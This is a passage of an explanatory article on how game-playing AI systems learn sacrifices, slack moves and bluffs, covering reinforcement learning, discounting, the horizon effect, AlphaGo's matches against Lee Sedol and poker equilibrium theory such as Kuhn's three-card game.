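# Sacrifice, bluffing and delayed payoff in game-playing AI systems

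## How a program learns to give something up now for a later gain

Many of the strongest AI systems since 2016 for games such as chess, Go, poker and StarCraft learned much of their play from games against themselves. Part of what they learned was to accept a loss now for a later gain. A chess program may sacrifice a knight for an attack that takes twenty moves to arrive. A sacrifice is a move that lowers a visible count, such as material (the pieces a side still has on the board), for a gain expected later. A poker program may bluff, betting heavily on a weak hidden hand as it would on a strong one. In real-time strategy games, programs put resources into workers and buildings long before they fight.

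Most of these programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number that measures success, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Nobody has to tell the program when a sacrifice is good, but training must let the result at the end of a game change how the program chooses moves near the beginning.

### A short invented game

A small game called Toll is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Two players each have three coins and a runner at the start of a six-square track. On each turn, a player either moves their runner forward one square or pays a coin and doesn't move. Each player may pay only once, and after that their runner moves two squares a turn. The first player to reach the sixth square wins, and leftover coins are worth nothing.

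Paying uses up a coin and a turn, but a player who pays on the first turn gets home in four turns, while one who pays a turn later needs five and one who never pays needs six. The first player's opening move decides who can win. If the first player pays at once, their runner gets home on the seventh ply (a ply is one move by one side), just before the opponent's runner could. If the first player steps forward instead, the opponent can pay and win on the eighth ply.

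The *state* in Toll is everything that bears on the rest of the game: where the runners stand, who has paid and whose turn it is. An *episode* is one complete run of the game, from the first move to the result, after which the environment goes back to its starting position. The *reward* is the number the program receives after each step. In Toll it is 0 until the last move, and then 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The *return* is the total reward, possibly discounted, that training pushes the program to maximise within an episode:

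G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γ^t r_t

Here r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 1, the return in Toll is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

The program relies mainly on two learned components. A *policy network* is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible move in a position. For the opening position of Toll, it would output two numbers, one for paying and one for stepping, perhaps 0.5 each before training. A *value function* is a learned estimate of the expected result from a given position. While both sides still choose at random between paying and stepping, the correct values are the first player's win rates: about 70% from the start, 100% after paying on the opening move and 40% after stepping.

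The program learns from games it plays against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. At first, two copies of an untrained network play Toll at random. The copy that happens to pay early wins more often, so training raises the probability of paying early. Because the opponent is the same network, it soon pays early too, and the first copy can no longer rely on its opponent's mistakes.

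The value function can learn from one move at a time. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, gives the standard one-step update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R′ + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The program makes a move in state s, receives the reward R′ and arrives in state s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate for s and the estimate based on R′ and s′, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 1 and an untrained value function gives 0.5 everywhere. After the seven-ply win described above, the value of the last position before the end rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.55. The values of the six earlier positions do not change, because the position after each of them also had a value of 0.5. If the program plays the same game again, the value of the position one ply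 earlier rises to 0.505. The value of the opening position does not change until the seventh game.

The 0 in that sum means that a finished game has no further value. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) treats the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself, with reward 0 forever. The next game adds nothing to this game's return, so a program that gives something up for a later gain within one game is only limited evidence that it would do so elsewhere.

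*Search* means exploring possible continuations during play, before choosing a move. An evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops, and the program carries those scores back to the current position, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Plaat describes this combination of search and evaluation as the design of chess programs since the early 1950s. In Toll, a program that scores positions by counting coins will not pay on the opening move if it searches six plies ahead or fewer. At seven plies, it reaches the win and pays immediately. With a trained value function instead of the coin count, a one-ply search would be enough for the program to pay on the opening move.

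### Which move earned the win?

Suppose a program wins after making 100 moves. Some were excellent, some made no difference, and a few were probably mistakes that the opponent failed to punish. The result is a single number that comes after the last move. Pignatelli and colleagues call the task of linking actions to distant outcomes the temporal credit-assignment problem, and trace it to a question Marvin Minsky raised in 1961.

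The crudest method is to credit every move in a won game and blame every move in a lost one. Over enough games this works, because good moves turn up more often in wins. But if one move in a position wins 58% of the time and another wins 52%, a program that learns only from results needs about 550 games with each move before the difference reaches two standard errors. In the middle of a game of chess or Go, the same position rarely comes up twice, so a neural network has to apply what it learned from similar positions.

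Plaat notes that the end signal becomes less reliable as more steps separate an action from its reward. Pignatelli and colleagues add that many actions have no influence at all. Both problems occur in Toll. Once the first player has paid, every later move by that player is forced, yet the crude method gives those moves as much credit as the payment that won the game.

A value function eases the problem by estimating the result before the game ends. If the estimate after move 30 already reflects how such positions usually end, the program can judge move 30 by the change in the estimate, without waiting for move 100. It can therefore learn to sacrifice a knight without connecting the loss to a checkmate forty moves later, provided it has learned that positions like the one right after the loss tend to lead to wins. If the value function is wrong about such positions, however, the error spreads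 to its estimates for earlier positions, just as a correct estimate would.

### What a discount factor does to a distant payoff

With a discount factor γ, a payoff k steps away has weight γ^k. If γ = 0.99, a result 100 moves away counts for 0.99^100, or about 0.37, of its full value. The half-life, the number of steps after which a reward has lost half its weight, is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). The effective horizon is about 1/(1−γ) steps, which equals the return from a reward of 1 at every step forever (1 + γ + γ² + …). It is a rule of thumb rather than a cut-off, because at γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps and a reward that far away still keeps about 0.37 of its value.

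| γ | Weight of a payoff 100 steps away | Half-life in steps | Effective horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.997 | 0.74 | 231 | 333 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 693 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | none | unlimited |

Small changes in γ near 1 matter a great deal, and designers choose its value to suit the game. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark for programs that combine learning with search, uses 0.997 for Atari video games, 0.999 for the number puzzle 2048 and 1 for a board game. OpenAI raised γ during the training of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. Each step is one decision, so the half-life in seconds depends on how often the program decides. With γ at 0.997, the half-life is 231 steps, or about 15 seconds for an Atari program that decides once every four frames at 60 frames a second.

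A board-game program can do without a discount. Discounting serves partly to keep the return finite when rewards could go on forever, but a board game ends, and a late win counts as much as an early one. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides see the whole position, Plaat normally sets γ = 1, which means no discount. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced the program MuZero, the value function learns from the final outcome in board games and from a discounted sum of future rewards elsewhere. Leaving out rewards before the end matters as much as leaving out the discount, because a reward for each captured piece would teach a program to capture pieces even in games it went on to lose.

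Discounting changes what a program prefers. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a win 10 moves away is worth 0.90 and a win 50 moves away is worth 0.61, so the program takes the quicker win. A loss is worth −0.90 at 10 moves and −0.61 at 50, so a losing program drags the game out. Neither preference does much harm when the outcome is certain, but when it is uncertain, the discount can distort the choice badly. If a loss counts as 0, a 41% chance of winning in 10 moves scores 0.371 and a certain win in 100 moves scores 0.366, so the program would choose the 41% chance. Discounting also lowers the value of a long-term sacrifice, because the gain comes many moves later.

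The opposite problem appears at γ = 1, where a winning program has no reason to finish the game quickly. Arthur Samuel described this in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), using the example of two kings against one, which is nearly always a win. Every move the program examined led to another winning position, though perhaps only one led directly to the win and the rest wasted time. Samuel therefore reduced each score slightly for every ply it was passed back through the search, which is in effect a discount so small that it only breaks ties. Among otherwise equal positions, the program then took the shorter route when ahead and the longer one when behind.

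### A loss on the board and a loss in the estimate

Suppose a chess program has to choose a move in a level position. After the best quiet move, its estimated score is 0.52, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. It could instead put a knight where a pawn can take it. If the opponent takes the knight, lines open towards the king and the estimate is 0.58. If the opponent declines, the estimate is 0.64. The opponent should take the knight, because that reply is worse for the program. The knight move is therefore worth 0.58, which is more than 0.52, so the program plays it.

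Once the pawn takes the knight, the program is three points down on the usual count, in which a knight equals three pawns, but 0.06 up by its own estimate. Its calculation includes no penalty for losing the knight, because the return never included a reward for having one. An extra knight raises the value function's estimate only so far as positions with an extra knight tend to win, and here other tendencies outweigh that one. A program that has learned only from results may not keep the counts that people do, of pieces in chess, chips in poker and stones in Go.

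The value of a position under best play already includes the best move available in it, so an exact estimate would have been 0.58, rather than 0.52, before the knight moved. A rise on the program's own turn therefore means that the search has found something missing from the first estimate. A fall usually means that the opponent has found a reply the search overlooked. Programs do deliberately choose moves they rate lower, but mainly during training, to test whether the rating is right.

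### Why machines had a name for grabbing material

For decades chess players expected computers to hold on to every pawn. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, the world champion Garry Kasparov called them "notoriously materialistic" because they calculated as far as time allowed and then judged the resulting positions mainly by material. Samuel's earlier checkers program also used material to judge positions. It scored them with a weighted sum of features, the first of which was the advantage in pieces. Samuel fixed that feature's sign by hand. With the sign reversed, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them.

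Kasparov was writing about the first game of his match against IBM's Deep Blue, on 10 February 1996, when the machine offered him a pawn. He saw no forced way for it to win the pawn back, and took the move for a sign of a new kind of intelligence. Later he learned that Deep Blue had calculated that it would recover the pawn six moves later. "The computer didn't view the pawn sacrifice as a sacrifice ..." he wrote. Deep Blue was still counting pawns, but its search went deep enough to reach a position where the count was level again. Similarly, the coin-counting search in Toll pays on the opening move once it looks seven plies ahead. To give up a pawn it will never win back, a program needs an evaluation in which other things can outweigh the pawn.

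Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the horizon effect, the errors that arise when a program stops its search at some depth and scores the position there. The program cannot account for anything beyond that depth, so if a loss is unavoidable, it treats delaying the loss past that depth as preventing it.

*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) works through an example with a three-ply search. A white bishop is trapped, and a black pawn will soon win it. The program finds that it can first advance a pawn, which Black captures, using up two plies. The bishop retreats on the third, and the search ends with the bishop still on the board. Beyond that point the program checks only captures, so it misses the black pawn's next advance, which traps the bishop. The program therefore gives up its own pawn. The threat is still there on its next turn,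 so it gives up a rook for a bishop to gain another delay. Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves in a row and turn a won game into a hopeless one. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 article, shows an endgame that Black wins by letting a doomed rook go. Many programs of the time threw away four pawns trying to save the rook, and drew.

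Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which the program takes a gain too soon. In one position, White has a pawn close to promotion, and two quiet bishop moves would ensure that it becomes a queen without letting Black give up a knight for it. A program that searches three plies pushes the pawn at once and wins only the knight, because the larger gain comes beyond those three plies.

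Deeper search moves the cut-off but does not remove it, and in 1974 it took a lot of computation. Berliner cites a queen sacrifice by a former world champion that takes 19 plies to end in checkmate, at a time when the best programs looked about five plies ahead. With ten moves to consider at each turn, five plies make 100,000 lines of play and 19 plies make 10 billion billion. A value function trained on finished games helps because its score at the cut-off partly reflects how such positions turned out later, so the search does not have to reach the payoff itself.

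The trapped bishop also shows why a program's estimate cannot establish whether a sacrifice is sound. When the program gave up its pawn, its material count fell but its estimate held up, as with the knight worth 0.58. Only a deeper search or the rest of the game could distinguish the two moves.

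## AlphaGo, 2016 to 2017: playing for the chance of winning, not the margin

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White receives 7.5 points for moving second, so there are no draws and the narrowest win is by half a point. Chess programs combined deep search with a hand-written evaluation function, but this approach never worked well in Go. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for judging who was ahead in the middle of a game.

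AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, learned from finished games how to evaluate positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016.

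### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate strong human players, using about 30 million positions from games between them on an online server. The network predicted the human move in 57% of positions it had not seen before.

A copy of this network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The only reward was the final result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each game, training changed the network's weights ρ according to

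Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to move a in position s, and z is the result. This is the crude method of credit assignment, but with 1.28 million games, played in a day, it was enough. The new network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games. Nothing in z depends on the margin, so a win by half a point changed the weights exactly as much as a win by fifty.

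The third stage produced AlphaGo's value function, the value network. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the error to 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

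During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of continuations by running many simulated lines of play from the current position. At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, on a scale from −1 to +1, and u is a bonus for moves the search has not tried much:

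u = c · P · √(total visits to the position) / (1 + visits to this move)

P, the prior, is the probability the imitation network gives the move, and c is a constant. The imitation network worked better here than the stronger self-play network, presumably because people choose from a wider range of promising moves, as Silver and colleagues suggest.

When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives one estimate. The other comes from a fast playout, in which a much simpler policy plays both sides to the end of the game, taking 2 microseconds a move where the full policy network takes 3 milliseconds. The simpler policy matches the expert's move only 24% of the time, but its games reach a final score. AlphaGo averages the two estimates and uses the result to update Q for every move on the path. When time is up, it plays the move with the most visits.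 The version that used both estimates won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also removed the playouts and the hand-made descriptions of the position, and merged the policy and value networks into one. Training minimised the loss

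l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate v towards the result z. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards π, the proportions in which the search visited the moves, and the third keeps the weights θ small. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network no longer needs the result to learn which moves were good.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's games against itself centred on capturing stones, much like a beginner's. After 70 hours, a typical game had several battles and ended in a half-point win, though nobody had told the program to care less about captures. After 72 hours it was well beyond human level, beating the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It still needed search to play this well. After a longer run of 40 days, the network was rated 5,185 with search but 3,055 when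 it just played its most probable move, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game against Lee. Move 37 was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press that stone towards the edge. Players usually do this to a stone on the third line from the edge, so their own stone lands on the fourth. AlphaGo did it to a stone on the fourth line, so its own stone landed on the fifth.

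The drawback is easy to count. If White answers by extending along the fourth line, each new stone secures the three empty points between it and the edge, one more than a stone on the third line would. In return, Black gets stones facing the centre, whose value depends on the rest of the board.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes two from the DeepMind team. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalled that Go players were so shocked by the move that they wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching in London, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the games. Baker paused, then tried to work out why the program had chosen the move. People in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

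Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The search can overcome such a low prior because the bonus for an untried move grows as the search visits other moves. With c = 5, the value DeepMind used against Fan Hui, an untried move with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.16 after 100,000 simulations of other moves. A favourite with a prior of 0.3 and 50,000 visits has a bonus of only 0.01. The search will therefore eventually try the unlikely move, but will return to it thousands of times only if the results are good. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high action value (Q in the formula) to make up for its low prior.

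The payoff from move 37 was partly delayed, if measured in territory. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) connects the move with two earlier ones. AlphaGo's move 15 was a small threat that players normally save for much later. Move 29 added to it, move 37 made the whole formation work, and Black ended up with about 10 points of territory there. Those points mattered, because Lee was only a few points behind when he resigned. But nobody knows how much territory Black would have had there after a more ordinary move 37.

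Most of the surprise came from AlphaGo's better judgment of the whole board. AlphaGo estimated that the position after move 37 was already at least as good as the alternatives, so it did not have to accept a worse position and wait for it to improve. People had made similar trades before. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, the player RobertJasiek noted that the professional Takemiya used to play on the sixth line, conceding fourth-line territory, when building a huge centre. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released that year, would have played one other exchange first and then the same move as AlphaGo.

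### Slack moves

Because AlphaGo's return ignored the margin, the program could give points away when it was ahead. Suppose it has two moves to choose from near the end of a game:

| | Chance of winning | Margin if it wins | Value with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Average margin if losses are by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 0.95 | 0.5 points | 0.90 | 0.2 points |
| Ambitious move | 0.90 | 10 points | 0.80 | 8.5 points |

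AlphaGo would play the safe move and win five more games in every hundred, while a program that maximised the average margin would play the ambitious one. Go players call a move *slack* when it gains less than it could. The safe move looks slack to an opponent who counts points, because it gains nine and a half fewer than the ambitious move.

AlphaGo gives up the 9.5 points for a higher chance of winning, and its estimate of that chance includes the increase as soon as it makes the move. Its objective doesn't include the margin, so the move isn't generous, though it can look as if the stronger player were letting the weaker one keep the score close. The move isn't patient either, because a patient player accepts less now to have more later, and AlphaGo never gets the points back in any form.

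Some slack moves don't make the win any safer. If every reasonable move wins with a probability of about 0.99, the differences between them are smaller than the errors in the program's estimates, so it may give up several points for nothing. Samuel's checkers program had the same problem with two kings against one.

Earlier Go programs sometimes used *dynamic komi*, which changes White's compensation inside the search so that a one-sided game looks close. AlphaGo did not use it. Wu instead made KataGo's search maximise the chance of winning plus a smaller term that rises with the expected score. A simplified version adds 0.001 to the winning chance for every point of margin. In the example above, the safe move still scores higher, at 0.9505 to 0.910. If the chances were 0.990 for the half-point win and 0.985 for the ten-point win, the totals would be 0.9905 and 0.995, and the program would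 choose the ten-point win.

KataGo's actual score term flattens out far from the score it currently expects, so huge margins add little. The term also helps when KataGo is losing. When every move loses, a program that counts only wins rates them all almost equally, while KataGo still gives higher ratings to moves that keep the score close. But KataGo will sometimes accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a larger margin.

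### Game four

Lee lost the first three games. In the fourth he played White, and AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. At move 78, Lee wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre. According to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, AlphaGo made its mistake on the next move.

Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, reported during the game that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well and had no "realisation" until move 87. He then explained that he only meant the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87", according to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). By then AlphaGo had played four moves (79, 81, 83 and 85) to protect an advantage it no longer had.

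The wedge, move 78, probably had a refutation. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, apetresc (2016) asked whether Black could have answered one point away from where AlphaGo did, leaving White with at best a fight for survival that Black was likely to win. The day after the game, the American professional Michael Redmond was convinced that the move did not work, though it drew a fatal mistake from AlphaGo that the DeepMind team was still trying to understand (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*).

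Part of the explanation may be that AlphaGo had hardly looked at the move. Google put its probability at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. A player in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* reasoned that few simulations would have included the wedge before Lee played it. Even fewer would have reached it when AlphaGo was choosing the earlier moves that made it possible, because it was then several plies down the tree. In a position with 1,000 visits, the bonus for a move with a prior of 0.0001 is 0.016, a tenth of what it would be with 100,000. The search could therefore find an unlikely move for AlphaGo but miss an unlikely reply. This does not explain move 79, because the wedge was already on the board and the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning.

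After the estimate fell, AlphaGo played badly. By apetresc's account, it "basically melted down" and threw away its remaining *aji*, the possibilities that remain around stones that look dead. It resigned after 180 moves. Programs that search with random playouts are prone to such mistakes when they are losing. Suppose quiet play wins 10% of simulations, and a crude threat wins 5% if the opponent answers it and 100% if not. If the simulated opponent overlooks the threat one time in five, the threat scores 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%. The program plays the threat, the real opponent answers it, and the program's position is worse than before. Berliner's horizon effect made chess programs lose pawns in much the same way.

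AlphaGo won game five, by contrast, despite what looked like another blunder. *Challenge Match*, a commentary by Fan, the beaten European champion, uses AlphaGo's own data to explain what happened. AlphaGo exchanged move 58 for 59 and a group of its stones died, but its estimated chance of winning barely changed. The dead stones could come back to life in one variation, so an attack at the bottom that would have failed earlier now worked. By move 68 AlphaGo had gained a lot there, and its estimate was above 70%. Fan still thought that AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle the game at once.

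AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning held steady after it lost stones in game five and after Lee's wedge in game four, but the estimate was correct only in game five. AlphaGo had no independent check that could have exposed the error in game four in time. The playouts were meant to correct the value network, but they relied on a weak policy that could miss the same replies. AlphaGo Zero's single network was far more accurate, but it made the program depend even more on one learned estimate. Later Go programs built this way still misjudged some ladders (long capturing chases) and groups of stones that form a ring.

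## Why a perfect poker player bluffs and slow-plays: the theory from 1928 to 2015

Both players in Go see the whole board, but poker players hold cards that their opponents can't see, and their bets reveal something about those cards. If a player bets only with good hands, the opponent can *fold* (give up the hand and the chips already in the pot) whenever that player bets.

The mathematician John von Neumann thought games with hidden information were closer to life than games without it. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) quotes him as saying, "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception." His *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928) contains the minimax theorem, which says that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy, possibly randomised, that secures a certain average result whatever the opponent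 does. When both players use such strategies they are in *equilibrium*, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

Von Neumann later solved a simple model of poker, and the solution includes bluffing. Both players pay an *ante*, a fixed stake, into the pot, and each receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. The first player can bet or *check* (decline to bet), and after a check the higher hand wins. After a bet, the second player folds or *calls* by matching it. Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* gives the equilibrium for a bet the size of the pot: the first player bets with the best two ninths of hands and the worst ninth, and checks with the rest. The first player bluffs with the worst hands because any weak hand loses to a call, while a middling hand can still win after a check.

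Bluffing can work even when the opponent knows the bluffer's strategy. *When to Hold ’Em* (Parsons, Tingley and Zajdela, 2021) shows this with a game in which each player antes $1 and rolls a hidden die, and only the first player may bet another $1. The second player knows the first player's strategy in advance. If the first player bets with a 4, 5 or 6, the first player loses an average of 1/36 of a dollar per game. Betting with a 1, 5 or 6 instead wins an average of 2/36 of a dollar, even though the opponent knows that some of those bets are made with a 1.

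### Kuhn's three-card game

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, which describes a game small enough to solve by hand. The game uses three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and takes one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player checks or bets one chip, and if the second player bets, the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

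The equilibrium strategies are:

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, opening move | bet with probability a | check | bet with probability 3a |
| First player, facing a bet after checking | fold | call with probability a + 1/3 | call |
| Second player, after a check | bet with probability 1/3 | check | bet |
| Second player, facing a bet | fold | call with probability 1/3 | call |

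The number a can be anything from 0 to 1/3, and the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand whatever its value. At a = 1/3, the first player always bets the king and bluffs with one jack in three. At a = 0, the first player always checks the king and waits for the opponent to bet. Slow-playing, which Kuhn called "underbidding", thus appears even in a three-card game, but it is optional because the first player does just as well at a = 1/3. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of a poker program that learns to exploit weak play, uses a = 1/3 for its equilibrium opponent, so that opponent never slow-plays a king. The second player's only equilibrium strategy includes bluffing.

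Suppose the first player has the jack, so the opponent is equally likely to have the queen or the king. Checking always loses the one-chip ante. Betting loses two chips against the king. Against the queen, it wins one chip two times in three and loses two chips otherwise, which averages 0. Betting therefore averages (−2 + 0)/2 = −1, the same as checking.

With the king, the first player wins an average of 7/6 chips by either betting or checking. A bet wins one chip from an opponent with the jack, who folds, and an average of 4/3 from an opponent with the queen, who calls a third of the time. A check wins one chip from an opponent with the queen and an average of 4/3 from an opponent with the jack, who bluffs a third of the time. With the queen, the first player checks and loses an average of 1/3 of a chip. Averaged over all three cards, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand.

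Since betting and checking give the same result, the first player would lose by changing the mixture only if the opponent reacted. When the first player bets jacks and kings in the ratio 1 to 3, a quarter of the bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls with the queen then averages ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1 chips, the same as folding. If the first player always bet the king but bluffed with half of the jacks, a third of the bets would be bluffs. Calling with the queen would then average −2/3, so the opponent would always call, and every bluff would lose two chips.

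An equilibrium bluff earns the same on average as checking, so it is not a sacrifice in the chess sense. The benefit comes when the player has the king. If the first player never bluffed, an opponent with the queen would always fold to a bet, and betting the king would earn 1 instead of 7/6. These calculations all hold for a single hand, which is one complete episode, so the benefit doesn't depend on building a reputation for later hands.

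Miao (2014), in *Sandbagging in One-Card Poker*, added a raise to Kuhn's game and found that its average result did not change.

A player can bluff without randomising what to do with each hand. In von Neumann's model there are so many possible hands that each can have a fixed action, and the opponent still can't tell which hand is behind a bet. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* shows that this depends on allowing only one bet size. When there are many sizes to choose from, the player has to randomise with weak hands.

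### How often to bluff on the last round

The same reasoning gives a rule for the last round of betting. Suppose the pot is P, and a player who either has a certain winner or a certain loser can bet B. The opponent risks B to win P + B. If x is the share of bets that are bluffs, calling breaks even when

x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, so x = B / (P + 2B).

A bluffer risks B to win P. If the opponent calls with frequency c, bluffing breaks even when

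(1 − c)P = cB, so c = P / (P + B).

In Kuhn's game P = 2 and B = 1, so a quarter of the bets should be bluffs and a player with the jack should expect a call two times in three. The table gives both numbers. When a player bets with the jack, the opponent has either a king and always calls, or a queen and calls a third of the time.

| Pot | Bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Calling frequency |
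|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 200 | 2/5 | 1/3 |

With a bet of 100, the player should bluff once for every two bets with a strong hand. With a bet of 200, the player should bluff twice for every three bets with a strong hand. Larger bets allow more bluffs because the opponent has to risk more for each chip already in the pot.

The rule sets the share of bets that should be bluffs, so the number of bluffs depends on how often the player has a strong hand. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the example of a player who has the winning hand a quarter of the time and can bet the size of the pot. That player should bluff with one losing hand in six. If strong hands are common enough, there are too few losing hands to bluff with to reach that share. In *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, this happens with a pot-sized bet once the chance of a winning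 hand reaches two thirds. The player then bets every hand and the opponent always folds.

### Two betting rounds

Ferguson and Ferguson also solve the game with a second betting round, in which no new card can change the winner. With pot-sized bets, and few enough strong hands that both sides mix their actions, the opponent calls half the time on each round. For every four strong hands, the player bets five losing ones on the first round but only two of those again on the second. Bluffs therefore make up more than half of the first bets but only a third of the second. The player can bluff more often on the first round because an opponent who calls may face another, larger bet.

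In that game the opponent can never bet, so checking a strong hand gains nothing and loses a chance to build the pot. If the pot is 100 and all bets are pot-sized, an opponent who calls twice pays 100 and then 300. If both players check the first round, the opponent can pay at most 100.

Now suppose the opponent can bet too, and a player has a hand that is sure to win. If the player bets, the opponent calls with probability c. An opponent who has called once calls the next bet half the time. On top of the existing pot, betting earns

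c × (100 + ½ × 300) = 250c.

If the player checks, the opponent bets 100 with probability q. The player just calls, then bets 300 on the last round. Some of the opponent's bets were bluffs, so suppose the opponent calls this one only a third of the time, which makes 200 in all. If the opponent checks too, the player bets 100 on the last round and gets a call half the time, for an average of 50. Checking therefore earns

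200q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 150q.

If the opponent calls the first bet half the time, betting earns 125, and checking is better only if the opponent bets more than half the time. If the opponent calls only a quarter of the time, betting earns 62.5, and checking is better if the opponent bets more than 1/12 of the time. Slow-playing therefore works best with a hand so strong that the opponent has little to call with.

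*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) gives an example from Texas hold'em, where players combine two private cards with shared ones. A player holds two aces, and the first three shared cards are an ace, a seven and a two, all of different suits. A bet would make most opponents fold, while a check gives an opponent with a weaker hand the chance to improve and put more money in the pot later. Checking carries little risk here because the player has three of the four aces, so few opponents can have much yet, and the shared cards offer little chance of a straight or a flush. If a straight or a flush were more likely, letting opponents see the next card for free could lose the player the whole pot.

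These calculations take the opponent's habits as fixed. In equilibrium, the opponent also adjusts to how often a check hides a strong hand, and whether slow-playing is worthwhile depends on the size of the bets. Kuhn varied the bet in the three-card game and found that the first player always bets the king if the bet is smaller than the ante, and always checks it if the bet is between one and two antes. Betting the king wins an extra bet when the opponent calls with the queen, and checking it wins one when the opponent bluffs with the jack. With a bet of half the ante, the opponent calls with 60% of queens and bluffs with 20% of jacks. With a bet of one and a half antes, the opponent bluffs with 43% of jacks and needs to call with only 14% of queens. At a bet of exactly one ante, both figures are a third, which is why the first player can either bet or check the king in Kuhn's original game.

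In *Uniform(0,1) Two-Person Poker Models*, Ferguson, Ferguson and Gawargy find a similar condition with a continuous range of hands. The first player should check the very best hands if the opponent's bet is larger than their own. If the two bets are equal, checking and betting the best hands are both equilibrium choices, but Ferguson and colleagues prefer betting in practice because an opponent who is slightly too timid will check hands they should bet, and a player who was waiting for that bet loses money.

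A player who slow-plays strong hands also needs to bluff by playing some weak hands the same way. When Ferguson and colleagues allow a pot-sized raise after a check, the first player checks the best 4% of hands in order to raise, and does the same with another 2% that are much weaker. A third of these raises are therefore bluffs, as the last-round rule requires for a pot-sized bet.

Traps become common when several players act in turn. In the three-player game of *Quantized Poker* (2009), the last player often tries to steal the pot with a low hand after two checks. About 28% of the time, at least one of the first two players is slow-playing a high hand. Slow-playing is risky because the last player may also check and add nothing to the pot.

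### Counterfactual regret minimisation

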